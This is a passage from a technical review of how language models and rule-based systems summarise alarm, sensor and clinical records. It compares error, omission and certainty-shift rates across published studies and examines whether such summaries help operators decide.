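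The filter's F1 score of 0.92 for critical alerts combines recall with precision (here, the share of kept alerts that were critical), so from that score alone, recall could be anywhere from 85% to 100%. The researchers identified critical alerts from engineers' incident reports, so an alert about a fault that nobody wrote up counts as noise.

The score is also a poor measure of how well the filter handles incidents that produce few alerts. An F1 of 0.92 requires a precision of at least 85%, so at least 12,700 of the platform's 15,000 remaining alerts a day were critical. With about 15 incidents a day in the test data, that averages more than 800 per incident. The filter could miss an incident with a single alert and its F1 score would hardly change. A more useful measure would be the share of incidents for which the filter kept at least one critical alert.

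### What the evaluation of the summaries left out

The researchers tested the summaries only on the gaming platform. The language model, DeepSeek V3, was right about whether alerts needed action 98.5% of the time and about the root cause 90.5% of the time. Two engineers rated the summaries an average of 4.8 out of 5 for actionability and 4.9 for relevance. Those ratings fell to about 3 when the model did not have the company's documents and old incident tickets. The researchers had no reference summaries and did not count how many critical alerts the model received but left out of its output.

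The 98.5% accuracy figure combines two very different errors. An unnecessary message wastes some of an engineer's time, but a wrong decision to send nothing hides the fault. If the model decides once a minute, a 1.5% error rate means about 22 wrong decisions a day, on a platform with about 15 incidents a day. The combined figure does not show how many of those were wrong decisions to send nothing, and that number matters a great deal.

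The format of the summary also causes omissions, because it lists at most five alerts when more than a dozen critical ones can remain in a single minute. This does little harm if all the alerts are symptoms of one fault, but if two unrelated faults happen at once, the summary may explain one and leave out the other.

Yu and colleagues report that the average time to recover from an incident fell from 156 minutes to 21 after the company introduced the system. They had no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed. The average could also have fallen even if a few incidents took longer because the filter or the model missed them.

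Another part of AlertGuardian gives some evidence of how engineers judge a model's choices about what to silence. A language model proposes changes to the alert rules, the software replays past alerts to confirm that no critical one would disappear, and engineers then accept or reject each proposal. Across four platforms, they accepted 81% of proposals to remove duplicate rules, but only 25% of those to change a threshold and 11% of those to add time conditions, such as silencing an alert during maintenance. The model that writes the summaries also decides every minute which alerts to hide from engineers, but no engineer reviews those decisions before they take effect.

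## What errors do models make when turning short data records into text?

Recent large models make few errors when they are given only a handful of facts and told to report them all. As late as 2024, most texts that open models wrote from data contained at least one error. This field, called data-to-text, is much older than language models and began with programs that followed hand-written rules.

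### Rule-based summaries of sensor data

Yu, Reiter and colleagues (2007), in *Choosing the content of textual summaries of large time-series data sets*, describe SumTime-Turbine, a prototype that turned 100 kilobytes or more of gas turbine readings into a few sentences. Its pattern detector searched the readings for known shapes, such as a step (a sudden move to a new level) or a damped oscillation (a swing that dies away). An abstraction stage turned these shapes into broader statements, such as that one disturbance had affected several sensors. A selection stage kept the most significant statements. Of the last two stages, one chose the words and merged related facts into a single sentence, and the other applied the grammar.

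In *Summarizing Neonatal Time Series Data*, Sripada, Reiter and colleagues built a sister program for babies in intensive care, and its output shows how a rule can lose a signal. The program fitted straight lines to a baby's blood pressure, with a limit on how far a reading could lie from its line. With a limit of 10, the program reported a pressure that was stable around 30, rose to 41 over 28 minutes and then fell to 34. With a limit of 30, it left out the rise and fall and wrote "BP is stable around 30 kpa until 5:59:59."

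A doctor who described the same readings called a pressure of 30 inadequate and noted a further fall at 4:20, but neither computer-generated text mentioned either point. "Stable around 30" matches the numbers, but it would reassure a reader who didn't know that 30 was too low.

The program also almost certainly should have written mmHg instead of kilopascals, because 30 kilopascals is 225 mmHg, far above any baby's blood pressure. The doctor's text has the same error. A rule-based program repeats a mistake like this in every report until somebody corrects the template.

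For compressor K-101, such a program could not attribute the filter's pressure drop to dust unless it had a rule about dust. It would call 112 °C "slightly warm" only if a rule set that range wrongly. But it can easily omit a signal, because it misses any pattern its designers did not list and any change smaller than its limits.

Cleaning the data can discard a real reading before the analysis begins. The neonatal program removed impossible values and used a median filter, which replaces each reading with the middle value of those around it, so a very brief spike disappears. Such a spike may be the first sign of a fault in a machine, whereas in a baby's blood pressure it may only mean that a nurse was taking blood.

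Engineers can find such gaps by reading the rules, but experts have to write them for each kind of equipment. Sripada and colleagues left interpretation out of their program because it would have needed too much specialist knowledge, although related research later produced BT-45, a more ambitious system for neonatal wards. A language model can write about almost any record without expert-written rules, but it can make errors that a rule-based program cannot.

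### How error rates have changed since 2024

Kasner and Dušek (2024), in *Beyond Reference-Based Metrics*, gave raw data to three open 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr. The models had to write weather forecasts, phone descriptions, ice hockey reports, captions for health statistics, and descriptions of people and places, without adding anything to the data. Human annotators found at least one error in 76% to 86% of the texts, depending on the model. GPT-4, as a judge, found at least one in 88% to 93%. The average text had about three errors in roughly 100 tokens.

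The kind of error depended on the record. The weather forecasts, which came from long and complicated data, had more than eight errors each. The descriptions of people and places came from short, simple records. They contradicted the records only 0.12 times per text on average, but contained 1.54 statements per text that nobody could check against the data. A model can add just as much to a short alarm record, such as the invented dust on K-101.

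During preparations, the researchers found that the models guessed a unit when the data did not give one. This is risky where several units are plausible, such as metres per second and kilometres per hour for wind speed. The models also tended to copy names from a sample text in the prompt into texts about something else. If a plant used an old report on compressor K-101 as its sample, the model might put K-101's faults in a report on another compressor.

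In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) ran newer models on the same benchmark. The table gives the average number of errors per text across the five subjects. The last column is for models the researchers had trained further on 40,000 short records with human-written descriptions.

| Model | Judge | Errors per text | After further training |
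|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | GPT-4 | 3.70 | – |
| Mistral, 7B | GPT-4 | 3.80 | – |
| Zephyr, 7B | GPT-4 | 3.35 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 2.32 | – |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | GPT-5.1 | 2.31 | 4.66 |
| Qwen3, 8B | GPT-5.1 | 1.32 | 1.53 |
| Qwen3, 32B | GPT-5.1 | 1.02 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 | 0.57 | – |

Qwen3 8B made fewer than half as many errors as the 2024 open models of about the same size, though the comparison is rough because the judge also changed. The best current models are well ahead of GPT-4.1 and probably make fewer errors than it does.

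These counts exclude omissions because Song and colleagues told their judges to ignore them. A text about K-101 could therefore leave out the low oil pressure and still count as free of errors.

The counts are also weak evidence about softening, which would mostly be classed as "misleading". Three researchers annotated 240 of the texts by hand. They agreed well on which models made more false statements (0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but their agreement on misleading statements was −0.07. Even specialists may therefore disagree about whether "slightly warm" is an acceptable description of a hot bearing unless the plant has defined "hot" in writing.

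### True, false and fictional facts

The most important reading on a machine is often the least expected. K-101's oil pressure is normal almost every day, and a model's training text probably describes similar machines working properly far more often than failing. A model might therefore treat an abnormal reading of 1.1 bar as a mistake and write something more usual. Researchers use the term "context–memory conflict" for a clash between a model's input and what it learned in training.

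Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, looked for this conflict in nine open models. They stored facts about Czech and Slovak people, places and events as triples, the format Priyanka's team used to test judges, with one to nine triples per record. To make false versions, they randomly replaced names, dates and other entries with others of the same type. For fictional versions, they used made-up entries.

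The models had to express every fact in a sentence or two, add nothing, and keep all numbers and dates as given. Each model wrote 11,388 texts in total, in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. An LLM judge, Kimi K3, rated the faithfulness of each text from 1 to 5, deducting points for omissions and inventions.

| Models | True facts | Fictional facts | False facts | English only | Upper Sorbian only |
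|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (over 100B), 2 models | 4.94 | 4.92 | 4.92 | 4.97 | 4.85 |
| Medium (over 4B), 4 models | 4.78 | 4.76 | 4.73 | 4.94 | 4.29 |
| Small, 3 models | 3.80 | 3.75 | 3.73 | 4.70 | 1.43 |

The two large models, Qwen3.5 122B and gpt-oss-120b, averaged 4.90 and 4.96 over all their texts. Across the nine models, texts based on false facts scored only 0.049 points lower than those based on true ones, and texts based on fictional facts scored 0.030 lower. An extra instruction to treat every fact as authoritative, even if it seemed false, made almost no difference to the average score.

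Omissions were rare too. Kimi found a missing fact in at most 0.5% of the large models' texts, whereas the models in the dementia-monitoring benchmark left out most of the abnormal events. The new study used more recent models, but much of the difference is probably due to its task, because the records were short and the models did not have to decide which facts to include.

### Two judges, two answers

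DeepSeek V4 Pro rated the same texts, and its scores were 0.177 points lower when the facts were false, a drop between three and four times as large as Kimi's. If the researchers had used only DeepSeek, they would have had good grounds to report a clear context–memory conflict.

To find out which judge to trust, the researchers rated 540 texts themselves and used those texts to improve the judges' instructions. They then rated another 108 that they had not used for this. On the second set, agreement with the human ratings (weighted kappa) was 0.71 for Kimi but only 0.35 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek had reached 0.56 on the first set, so a team that skipped the second check could have thought it adequate.

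Kimi was also biased, scoring more generously than the human raters by 0.35 points on true facts and 0.16 on false ones. The difference of 0.19 is about four times the penalty Kimi measured, so the penalty may come entirely from the judge rather than the models that wrote the texts.

The judges also differed on which errors were common. DeepSeek flagged an invention in 11.1% of the English texts and Kimi in 3.1%. Outside Upper Sorbian, Kimi found three to four times as many omissions as DeepSeek. The choice of judge would therefore affect whether an engineer focused on inventions or omissions.

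### Would an unlikely alarm survive?

The small penalty is encouraging for summarising alarms, because a model that will repeat an absurd claim about a national park should also be able to report low oil pressure.

But a model with a good average score can still make an error that operators fear, which is replacing a recorded value with a more plausible one. One record gave the date of the Battle of White Mountain as 2013, and Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the real year. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album because the singer had not yet been born. The equivalent on K-101 would be a summary that reports a healthy oil pressure when the record shows an abnormal one.

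The scoring makes such an error look minor. Under the judge's instructions, a text whose only flaw is one wrong value gets 4 out of 5. If that were the only kind of error, a model could average 4.90 with a wrong value in one text out of ten. The penalty of 0.049 could mean that about one extra text in 20 lost a point, or that about one in 80 fell from 5 to 1.

The conflict between the record and what the model expects may also be stronger in machine diagnostics, because the facts in the test were obscure. When Kochelka and colleagues asked the models whether each record was true, false or fictional, the two large models were right just over half the time, and the small ones hardly did better than guessing. A model that doesn't know when a Slovak railway opened has no remembered date to write in place of the one in the record. Models have much firmer expectations about common measurements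 such as blood pressure. In the dementia-monitoring benchmark, one summary gave a peak of 150 when the record showed 188. Such expectations would produce this kind of error, but one case is weak evidence that they did.

The test also required the models to express every fact, so it did not cover the easiest way to lose an unlikely reading, which is to leave it out. A model that summarises a long record has to choose what to include, and might drop the 1.1 bar reading as a probable sensor fault. Sometimes that judgement would be right, as with the false 10 °C reading at Argonne. The safest wording states the value and the doubt separately, for example "oil pressure 1.1 bar, low; sensor reading not confirmed".

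Evaluators could test this by seeding faults in machines and counting how often a reading's normal and critical values appear unchanged in the summary.

### Fine-tuning and swapped names

Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on examples of the reports an organisation wants, can make its reports look better but be less faithful. In *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation*, Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf (2026) had models describe a few highlighted cells of a table. Their main model was LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, which starts from a masked text and fills in the words over several rounds rather than from left to right.

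The researchers checked 30 texts by hand before fine-tuning and 30 after. The number of faithful texts fell from 14 to 8, and the number with a swapped name or other entity rose to 12 (40%). The best BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference text, still rose from 22.0 to 24.2, so the training would have looked successful on BLEU alone.

A difference of six texts in 30 could be chance, but an automatic check of whether the table supported the text also showed worse results after fine-tuning. With one example in the prompt, the score fell from 0.63 to 0.36, and the drop was statistically significant. The study did not measure omissions, and it covered only small or unusual models, so the effect may differ in size in the models that companies normally use.

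Swapped names deserve attention because they are hard to see. If a report has K-102 where the record has K-101, it still reads well, but the technician goes to the wrong compressor. Any reader would notice the errors of GPT-2, a much older model in the same test, which went off topic or repeated parts of its prompt in 40% of its texts.

In one published example, all the models named the film *Kids in Love* correctly but made up the name of the actress who played Evelyn. This may be because the input lacked her name. In this collection of tables, such a name often comes from the title of the web page, which Merimi and colleagues left out when they kept only the highlighted cells. If the training texts contain names that the input lacks, fine-tuning teaches a model to make up names.

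A plant could make the same mistake by training a model on its maintenance archive. An engineer's old report on K-101 might give dust as the cause because a technician had opened the filter and found it, while the alarm record for that day shows only a pressure drop. A model trained on many such pairs of records and reports would learn to add causes that aren't in the records.

In the results from Song and colleagues, fine-tuning cut the errors of the 32-billion-parameter model by 40% but doubled those of the smallest model. Most of the small model's added errors were in weather forecasts, where it went from 6.1 errors per text to 16.7. Its training records were short lists of facts, quite unlike weather data. When the researchers instead trained the small model on texts that the fine-tuned large model had written about relevant kinds of record, the best version averaged 0.98 errors per text,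 less than half the small model's original rate.

### Do larger models make fewer errors?

The title of Mahapatra, Roy and Garain (2025), in *Factual Inconsistency in Data-to-Text Generation Scales Exponentially with LLM Size*, sounds like a warning that errors multiply as models grow. The paper mostly reports the opposite. It fits this curve to the measurements:

*inconsistency = C × e^(βx) + D*

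Here *x* is the model's size, apparently in billions of parameters, *C* sets the height of the curve, and *D* is the inconsistency that remains however large the model gets. Where the curve fitted well, the rate *β* was negative, between −1.8 and −0.6, so inconsistency falls as size increases. Each additional billion parameters removes 45% of the inconsistency above *D* when *β* is −0.6, and 83% when it is −1.8. Most of the improvement occurs by 3 to 4 billion parameters. "Exponential" refers only to the shape of this decline, which fitted the data better than the power law researchers usually expect.

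The evidence comes from 19 fine-tuned models with at most 13 billion parameters each, drawn from three older families (Pythia, OPT and BLOOM). All the scores are automatic, and nobody checked the texts by hand.

In an appendix, Mahapatra and colleagues report an exception for two datasets, about restaurants and video games. Inconsistency rose with model size when the models always chose the most likely token or searched for the most likely sequence, settings that designers may well choose to get reproducible summaries. They suspect that the larger models had learned the training texts on these narrow subjects too closely. The same could happen with alarm reports from a single plant, which are also a narrow subject.

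Two of the same researchers had reached a less favourable conclusion a year earlier. In *Impact of Model Size on Fine-tuned LLM Performance in Data-to-Text Generation*, Mahapatra and Garain (2024) found that larger fine-tuned models wrote more readable and informative texts but "may sacrifice faithfulness". Their study used different automatic scores, most of which compare a text with a reference rather than with the data. That probably explains part of the disagreement, since a text can differ from the reference and still be true to the data.

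Newer models give better evidence that larger models generally make fewer errors, though the gains shrink as size increases. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3 made 2.31 errors per text at 1.7 billion parameters, 1.32 at 8 billion and 1.02 at 32 billion. On facts about people and places, the 8-billion version made fewer errors than the 32-billion one (0.27 against 0.45).

In the test with true and false facts, the large models' lead is also smaller than it looks, because much of it comes from Upper Sorbian, which the small models often failed to write at all. In English, the small models averaged 4.70, the medium ones 4.94 and the large ones 4.97. Qwen3.5 9B scored 4.84 overall, higher than the larger Llama 4 Scout at 4.77.

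A plant that wants to keep its data on its own computers may therefore lose little by using a recent model of about 10 billion parameters to turn short records into English text. It would still have to test the model on its own alarms, with the decoding setting it plans to use, because a model with only a slightly different average score can still give a wrong value in a critical alarm.

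## How often do fault reports invent claims or soften the verdict?

In an experiment on damaged bearings, a small language model wrote reports from a detector's findings. Between 10% and 18% of the reports contained an unsupported claim, depending on the model's instructions, and further training cut that to 2%. Softening was more common. Up to three quarters of the reports gave advice that did not match the strength of the evidence, mostly by asking for more checks on a fault that was almost certain. Nearly all other measurements of softening come from medicine, and in some of them models instead made doubtful findings sound definite.

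### Reports on damaged bearings

In *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a neural network diagnoses a bearing from its vibration, and a language model only writes up the diagnosis.

The diagnosis comes with a figure that an engineer can check. Each time a ball rolls over a damaged spot, it causes a small shock. For damage on the outer ring, the number of shocks per second is:

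*f = (n ÷ 2) × r × (1 − (d ÷ D) × cos α)*

Here *n* is the number of balls, *r* is the number of shaft rotations per second, *d* is the ball diameter, *D* is the diameter of the circle through the balls' centres, and *α* is the angle at which the balls touch the ring. For damage on the inner ring, the minus sign becomes a plus. The bearings in the test ran at 1,500 rotations a minute, which gives 76.32 shocks a second for the outer ring and 123.68 for the inner. The detector estimates the shock rate from the vibration, and a close match with the calculated value supports its diagnosis.

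The language model receives a record with the type of fault, the detector's confidence, the estimated rate and its match with theory, and a few figures on sudden bursts in the vibration. The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from 2024 with about 7 billion parameters, and had it write reports on the same 200 records in four ways:

- with a short prompt of 28 tokens
- with eight detailed rules, which set out the sections of the report and prohibited unsupported content
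- with the eight rules and a sample report
- with the short prompt again, but after fine-tuning on about 300 other records, each paired with a report by a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6

The raters did not know which version had written a report, and a second rater checked the counts of inventions.

| Share of reports | Short prompt | Eight rules | Rules and sample | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
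| With an unsupported claim | 18% | 12% | 10% | 2% |
| With an invented quantity | 10% | 6% | 4% | 0% |
| With all copied numbers correct | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| With advice that fits the evidence | 26% | 54% | 76% | 96% |

### Correct numbers next to invented ones

The unsupported claim rates correspond to 36, 24, 20 and 4 reports. The sample report made little difference, and the drop from 24 to 20 could easily be chance. The drop from 20 to 4 after fine-tuning is too large to be easily explained by chance.

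The model never miscopied a number, but a few of the prompted reports added a numerical estimate of how much longer the bearing would last. The record covers 16 milliseconds of vibration and contains no history of the damage, so the model had no basis for an estimate. The correct figures around such an estimate would make it more believable, and an operator could easily postpone a repair because of it.

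Other inventions are harder to recognise. In one case, the detector reported an outer-ring fault with full confidence and estimated 74.63 shocks a second, only 1.69 below the calculated value. With the eight rules, the model reported these figures correctly, but described the frequency as "consistent with resonance behavior" and attributed the bursts in the vibration to a "defect-induced impact source". The record did not mention resonance. The second claim sounds reasonable because the bearing was damaged, but healthy bearings also produce such bursts. An operator would take the bursts as further evidence of the fault, although the record does not link the two.

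Three specialists also compared 100 pairs of reports without knowing which model had written them. They gave the fine-tuned version 4.50 out of 5 for technical accuracy and the eight-rule version 3.54. Among other things, they liked that the fine-tuned reports explained the frequency the detector gave for healthy bearings, which the other reports did not. Such an explanation goes beyond the values in the record, so the raters had to judge which interpretations the evidence supported, and another team might have judged differently.

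### What the experiment leaves open

Fine-tuning worked where instructions failed, but the experiment shows this for only one small model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the training reports from the same eight rules, without fine-tuning for the task. If those reports were good enough to train the small model to make fewer unsupported claims, a strong model may follow the rules well enough from instructions alone. Chen and colleagues did not publish an unsupported claim rate for Opus, so this remains a guess.

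The training reports probably also explain why fine-tuning helped here, even though it made descriptions of web tables less faithful in the study by Merimi and colleagues. Opus wrote those reports from the record alone, so they contained few outside facts for the small model to imitate.

None of the 200 reports contained an invented quantity, but the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. The limit is somewhat higher than that because the records resemble each other, coming from at most 15 bearings that all ran at one speed. Technicians also damaged the bearings in a laboratory by cutting, engraving or drilling them, whereas bearings in service usually wear out gradually.

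The researchers did not count omissions. The model had little opportunity to leave anything out, because the record held so few values and each kind of evidence had a fixed section. The results therefore apply to a report on one diagnosed fault and are a poor guide to a summary of 275 alarms.

### Invented causes

Language models are probably more prone to inventing causes than other claims, because a report without a cause looks unfinished. Galitsky and Rybalov (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification for Preventing LLM Hallucinations in Process Control*, built 500 scenarios around this problem, including blocked pumps, sticking valves and runaway reactors. They focused on explanations that sound plausible but conflict with the sensor data or the physics of the plant.

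The proposed remedy is a logic program that checks whether the facts support the model's explanation, then looks for a rival explanation that could defeat it. This reportedly reduced wrong explanations substantially, especially where a plausible first answer contradicted the plant's recorded trends.

For compressor K-101, the first answer was dust in the filter. More air flowing through a clean filter would also raise the pressure drop. The program can compare the two explanations if the record includes the air flow; otherwise, it should report "cause not known".

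This does not test faithfulness, because a report that blamed dust would pass if nothing in the plant's data contradicted it. The 500 scenarios are therefore most useful for finding explanations that would send an operator to the wrong equipment, and less useful for estimating how often a model states a cause that nobody recorded.

A designer can also give the model causes to choose from. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft*, simulated 19 kinds of engine fault in a Cessna 172P light aircraft. For each suspected fault, their system gives the language model a written account of how the fault develops and which sensors it affects. With these accounts, the reports covered about twice as much of the chain from cause to effect.

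An engineer can then trace a stated cause to its source, which is an improvement. But the account describes the usual effects of such a fault, and the model may report one of them as having happened. If the account of an oil-cooler fault includes falling oil pressure, a report might say the pressure has fallen before any sensor has recorded it.

### Asking for another check

In the bearing experiment, the most common fault in the reports' advice was asking for further verification when the detector was more than 99% confident and the estimated shock rate was within 5% of the theoretical rate. In the case with 74.63 shocks a second, the eight-rule report recommended more checks, while the fine-tuned model's report recommended scheduling a repair.

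The detector's results show that more checking would have achieved little. Among diagnoses of a fault with more than 99% confidence, the detector was wrong in 7 of 15,960 cases (1 in 2,280) when its estimated rate was within 10 shocks a second of the calculated one. When the difference was larger, it was wrong in 7 of 905 cases (1 in 129). The contrast is large, though it rests on only 14 errors.

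An engineer should check the second group first. If every report asks for verification, the operator loses the detector's information about which group a warning belongs to, and a warning that deserves a second look reads like routine caution.

The detector may make more errors outside the laboratory, where its confidence could be just as high. Many engineers would want to confirm a fault before taking a machine apart, whatever the confidence figure. Whether advice to confirm the fault first counts as softening the verdict therefore depends on how reliable the detector is in that plant and how much a needless repair costs.

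These figures also cover the recommendation, not the diagnosis. A report can correctly diagnose an outer-ring fault with full confidence and still end with weak advice. Chen and colleagues did not separately count how often the model toned down the diagnosis.

### Lost severity

There is little evidence on how often models report a critical alarm as a minor one, as in the K-101 example, where the bearing is called "slightly warm". None of the industrial studies covered here measured this.

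The closest test comes from radiology. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (Paschali, Aali and colleagues, 2026) changed individual words in scan reports, for example from "mild" to "severe" or from "substantial" to "small". Six models then summarised the original and changed versions for patients. If a model conveys severity faithfully, its summary should change with the report.

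GPT-5-mini did best, but its summaries did not reflect 21.2% of the changed descriptive words, 22.3% of the changes in certainty and 23.7% of the changes in anatomical terms. The model received each version separately, so it could not have carried over the old word. More likely, it left the severity out of both summaries or used wording too vague to show the difference. "Vibration is high" is similarly vague, because it would fit 9.1 mm/s or twice that.

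Whole findings were easier. When the researchers deleted findings from a report, GPT-5-mini's summaries fully reflected the deletion about 88% of the time.

The figures for missed words are probably too high. An LLM judge listed the differences between the two summaries, and a program searched that list for the exact words the researchers had swapped, allowing only for variations such as plurals, so a faithful summary that replaced a medical word with an everyday one could count as a miss. The rates also combine changes that raised severity with changes that lowered it, so they do not show whether models tend to understate severity. Patients also need simpler language than maintenance engineers, who would presumably want the original term.

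Studies of framing, meaning what a text emphasises and in what tone, are even less closely related to alarms. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), most of the models changed the tone in 14.5% to 16% of their summaries of product reviews and news interviews, for instance from neutral to positive. Phi-3-mini, a small model, did so in 34.5%. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) tested 27 models on news and found that the models' summaries often contained more framing than summaries by people. These results make it plausible that a model would change the tone of an alarm report, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

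### A false all-clear

A report can also make a machine sound healthier than the evidence supports when the detector has found no fault. *Industrial Tokenization for LLM-Based Health Intelligence* (Li, Yuan and Wang, 2026) gives an example from the wind-turbine company Mingyang Smart Energy. Fixed rules condensed a month of vibration diagnoses into a short text that reported the machine's state separately from the signal's quality, and the researchers pasted this text into ChatGPT for interpretation.

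They published the records for two turbines:

| | WT-A, main bearing | WT-B, gearbox |
|---|---|---|
| Data available | 96.8% | 100% |
| Signal quality | normal | severely distorted on all 31 days |
| Fault indicated | on 22 days | never |
| Diagnosis | critical, valid | unreliable |
| Recommended action | priority monitoring and field inspection | inspect the vibration monitoring system |

The detector found no fault in WT-B's gearbox, but the signal was too distorted to use, so the gearbox could be healthy or about to fail. A summary could easily turn this record into "WT-B gearbox: complete data for the month, no fault indicated". Both statements match the record, but because the summary omits the distortion, they wrongly suggest that the gearbox is healthy.

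The same omission would affect which turbine gets attention. If an operator ranked a wind farm's turbines by fault days, WT-A would be near the top with 22 and WT-B at the bottom with none, next to turbines that really are healthy. Nobody would have a reason to inspect WT-B's sensors, so the distortion could continue for another month.

Li and colleagues present the two cases as a demonstration and did not measure how often ChatGPT or any other model makes this mistake. The demonstration was also easier than normal use, because WT-B's record already described the diagnosis as unreliable and the researchers asked ChatGPT directly whether the missing fault indication could count as evidence of a healthy gearbox. An operator who asks for a summary of 50 turbines gives no such hint. A harder test would provide only the distortion and the missing fault indication, and leave the model to connect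 them.

A detector can also miss damage when the signal is good. The bearing detector classed about 1% of recordings of damaged bearings (182 of 18,018) as normal. In most of these cases, its estimated frequency also moved towards the value for a healthy bearing, so both pieces of evidence wrongly pointed to a healthy bearing. A faithful report would have repeated the error to the operator.

### When "possible" becomes "is"

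A summary can easily drop the word "unreliable" from WT-B's record, and medical studies suggest that models often drop words of this kind. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) collected 9,184 phrases that express how certain a finding is, such as "possible", "likely" or "no evidence of", from 1,200 clinical documents. Three models summarised the documents for the next clinician.

With a plain prompt, the summaries included only 50% to 55% of the findings. Of those, 43% to 46% kept their original level of certainty, about 2% became less certain, and 38% to 42% lost the qualifying phrase and became definite statements, as when "possible pneumonia" became "pneumonia". An instruction to preserve uncertainty cut the share that became definite to between 24% and 29%.

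The models apparently interpreted most of these phrases correctly. When asked directly how certain a phrase was, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right one of five levels 78% of the time. BERTScore, a common measure of text similarity, stayed at around 82% in every condition, so an evaluator who relied on it would have missed the problem.

These rates are approximate because rules extracted the phrases, and human reviewers found only 82% of a sample correct. More than a third of the phrases were plain negatives such as "no" or "without", so the results also cover wording that is not cautious.

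This is compatible with the bearing experiment, where the model was too cautious, because the two studies measured different parts of a text. A model could drop "possible" to shorten a sentence, and so state a doubtful fault as a fact. The same report could then recommend another inspection for a certain fault, because such recommendations are a stock ending for maintenance reports.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on sentences from radiology reports. Half of the sentences contained a cautious phrase. The models only had to paraphrase each sentence, and an LLM judge decided which version sounded more certain.

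| Model | More certain | Less certain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15.5% | 3.1% |

Llama 3.3, an older open model, instead lowered the certainty of radiology sentences more often than it raised it. Certainty is also hard for people to judge. The study's human raters agreed only weakly with each other (0.25, where 1 is perfect), although the judge matched their average opinion better than a typical individual rater did.

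Belem and colleagues had five smaller or older models rewrite the findings section of whole radiology reports. Certainty changed in only 2% to 5% of the sentences, far below the rates Du and colleagues found. Much of the gap is probably due to what each team counted, since Belem and colleagues included every sentence they could match, and many of those were plain observations with no doubt to remove. Their models also did not have to shorten the text. The method for whole reports has barely been checked against human judgement, so neither range is a safe estimate for a machine summary.

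They also found that repeated rewriting made the problem worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. A summary that passes through several stages, as in the Volvo tool, could lose a detector's uncertainty in the same way. Always choosing the most likely token also increased the number of changes in certainty, and most of the additional changes made the text sound more certain.

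## Do operators decide better or worse with a summary?

In two hospital experiments, staff made better decisions from summaries written by experts than from graphs. The second experiment also tested summaries from a computer program, and staff decided no better with those than with the graphs. The program dates from the 2000s and followed hand-written rules. The closest industrial trial of a language model, at Volvo Cars, had eight testers and measured how hard the work felt.

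### Expert text, computer text and graphs

Law and colleagues (2005) showed 40 doctors and nurses in neonatal intensive care recordings from babies' monitors, each about 40 minutes long. Half appeared as graphs and half as text written by two experts, who described the readings without interpreting them. The staff then chose from a list of 18 possible actions. They chose more of the appropriate actions with text than with graphs, and took about as long. Most of them still preferred the graphs, so operators' preferences are a poor guide to which display helps them.

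Reiter, Gatt and colleagues, in *The Importance of Narrative and Other Lessons from an Evaluation*, point out that the experts took several hours to write some of these texts, far too long for a working ward. BT-45, the rule-based program from their project, wrote such texts automatically. Like SumTime-Turbine, the program for gas turbines, it picked out the most significant patterns in the readings, but it judged significance largely by medical importance.

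To test it, van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues (2008), in *When a Graph is Poorer Than 100 Words*, recruited 35 doctors and nurses from a unit in Edinburgh. Each of them worked through 24 scenarios from former patients, eight as graphs, eight as expert text and eight as BT-45 text, with three minutes for each. Nobody told them that a computer had written some of the texts. Three clinicians had decided in advance which actions were appropriate, inappropriate or neutral, and the score for each scenario was:

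*score = appropriate actions chosen ÷ all appropriate actions − inappropriate actions chosen ÷ all inappropriate actions*

Someone who chose one of the two appropriate actions and two of the 13 inappropriate ones would score 1/2 − 2/13, or 0.35, out of a maximum of 1.

The mean was 0.39 for expert text, 0.34 for BT-45 and 0.33 for graphs. Expert text beat each of the other two in pairwise comparisons, although the test of all three formats together narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.060). The staff used graphs every day and had never seen BT-45's texts, so roughly matching graphs is a fair result for BT-45. But 35 people are too few to rule out a modest difference between the two in either direction.

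Junior nurses averaged 0.43 with expert text, 0.31 with graphs and 0.28 with BT-45. This would fit the idea that inexperienced people gain most from a good summary and are least able to make up for a poor one. But the study had only eight junior nurses, and the statistical evidence that staff groups responded differently was weak.

### How BT-45 left out a faulty sensor

The clinicians had also named one main action for each scenario. BT-45 did about as well as the experts for five of the eight actions and clearly worse for the other three.

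| Main action | Expert text | BT-45 text |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust monitoring equipment | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| Manage temperature | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| No action | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Remove breathing tube | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Adjust air pressure support | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Adjust ventilation | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Clear airway by suction | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Support blood pressure | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Each row covers only three scenarios, so small differences mean little. The difference in the first row matters more because it accounts for about 60% of the net gap between the two columns.

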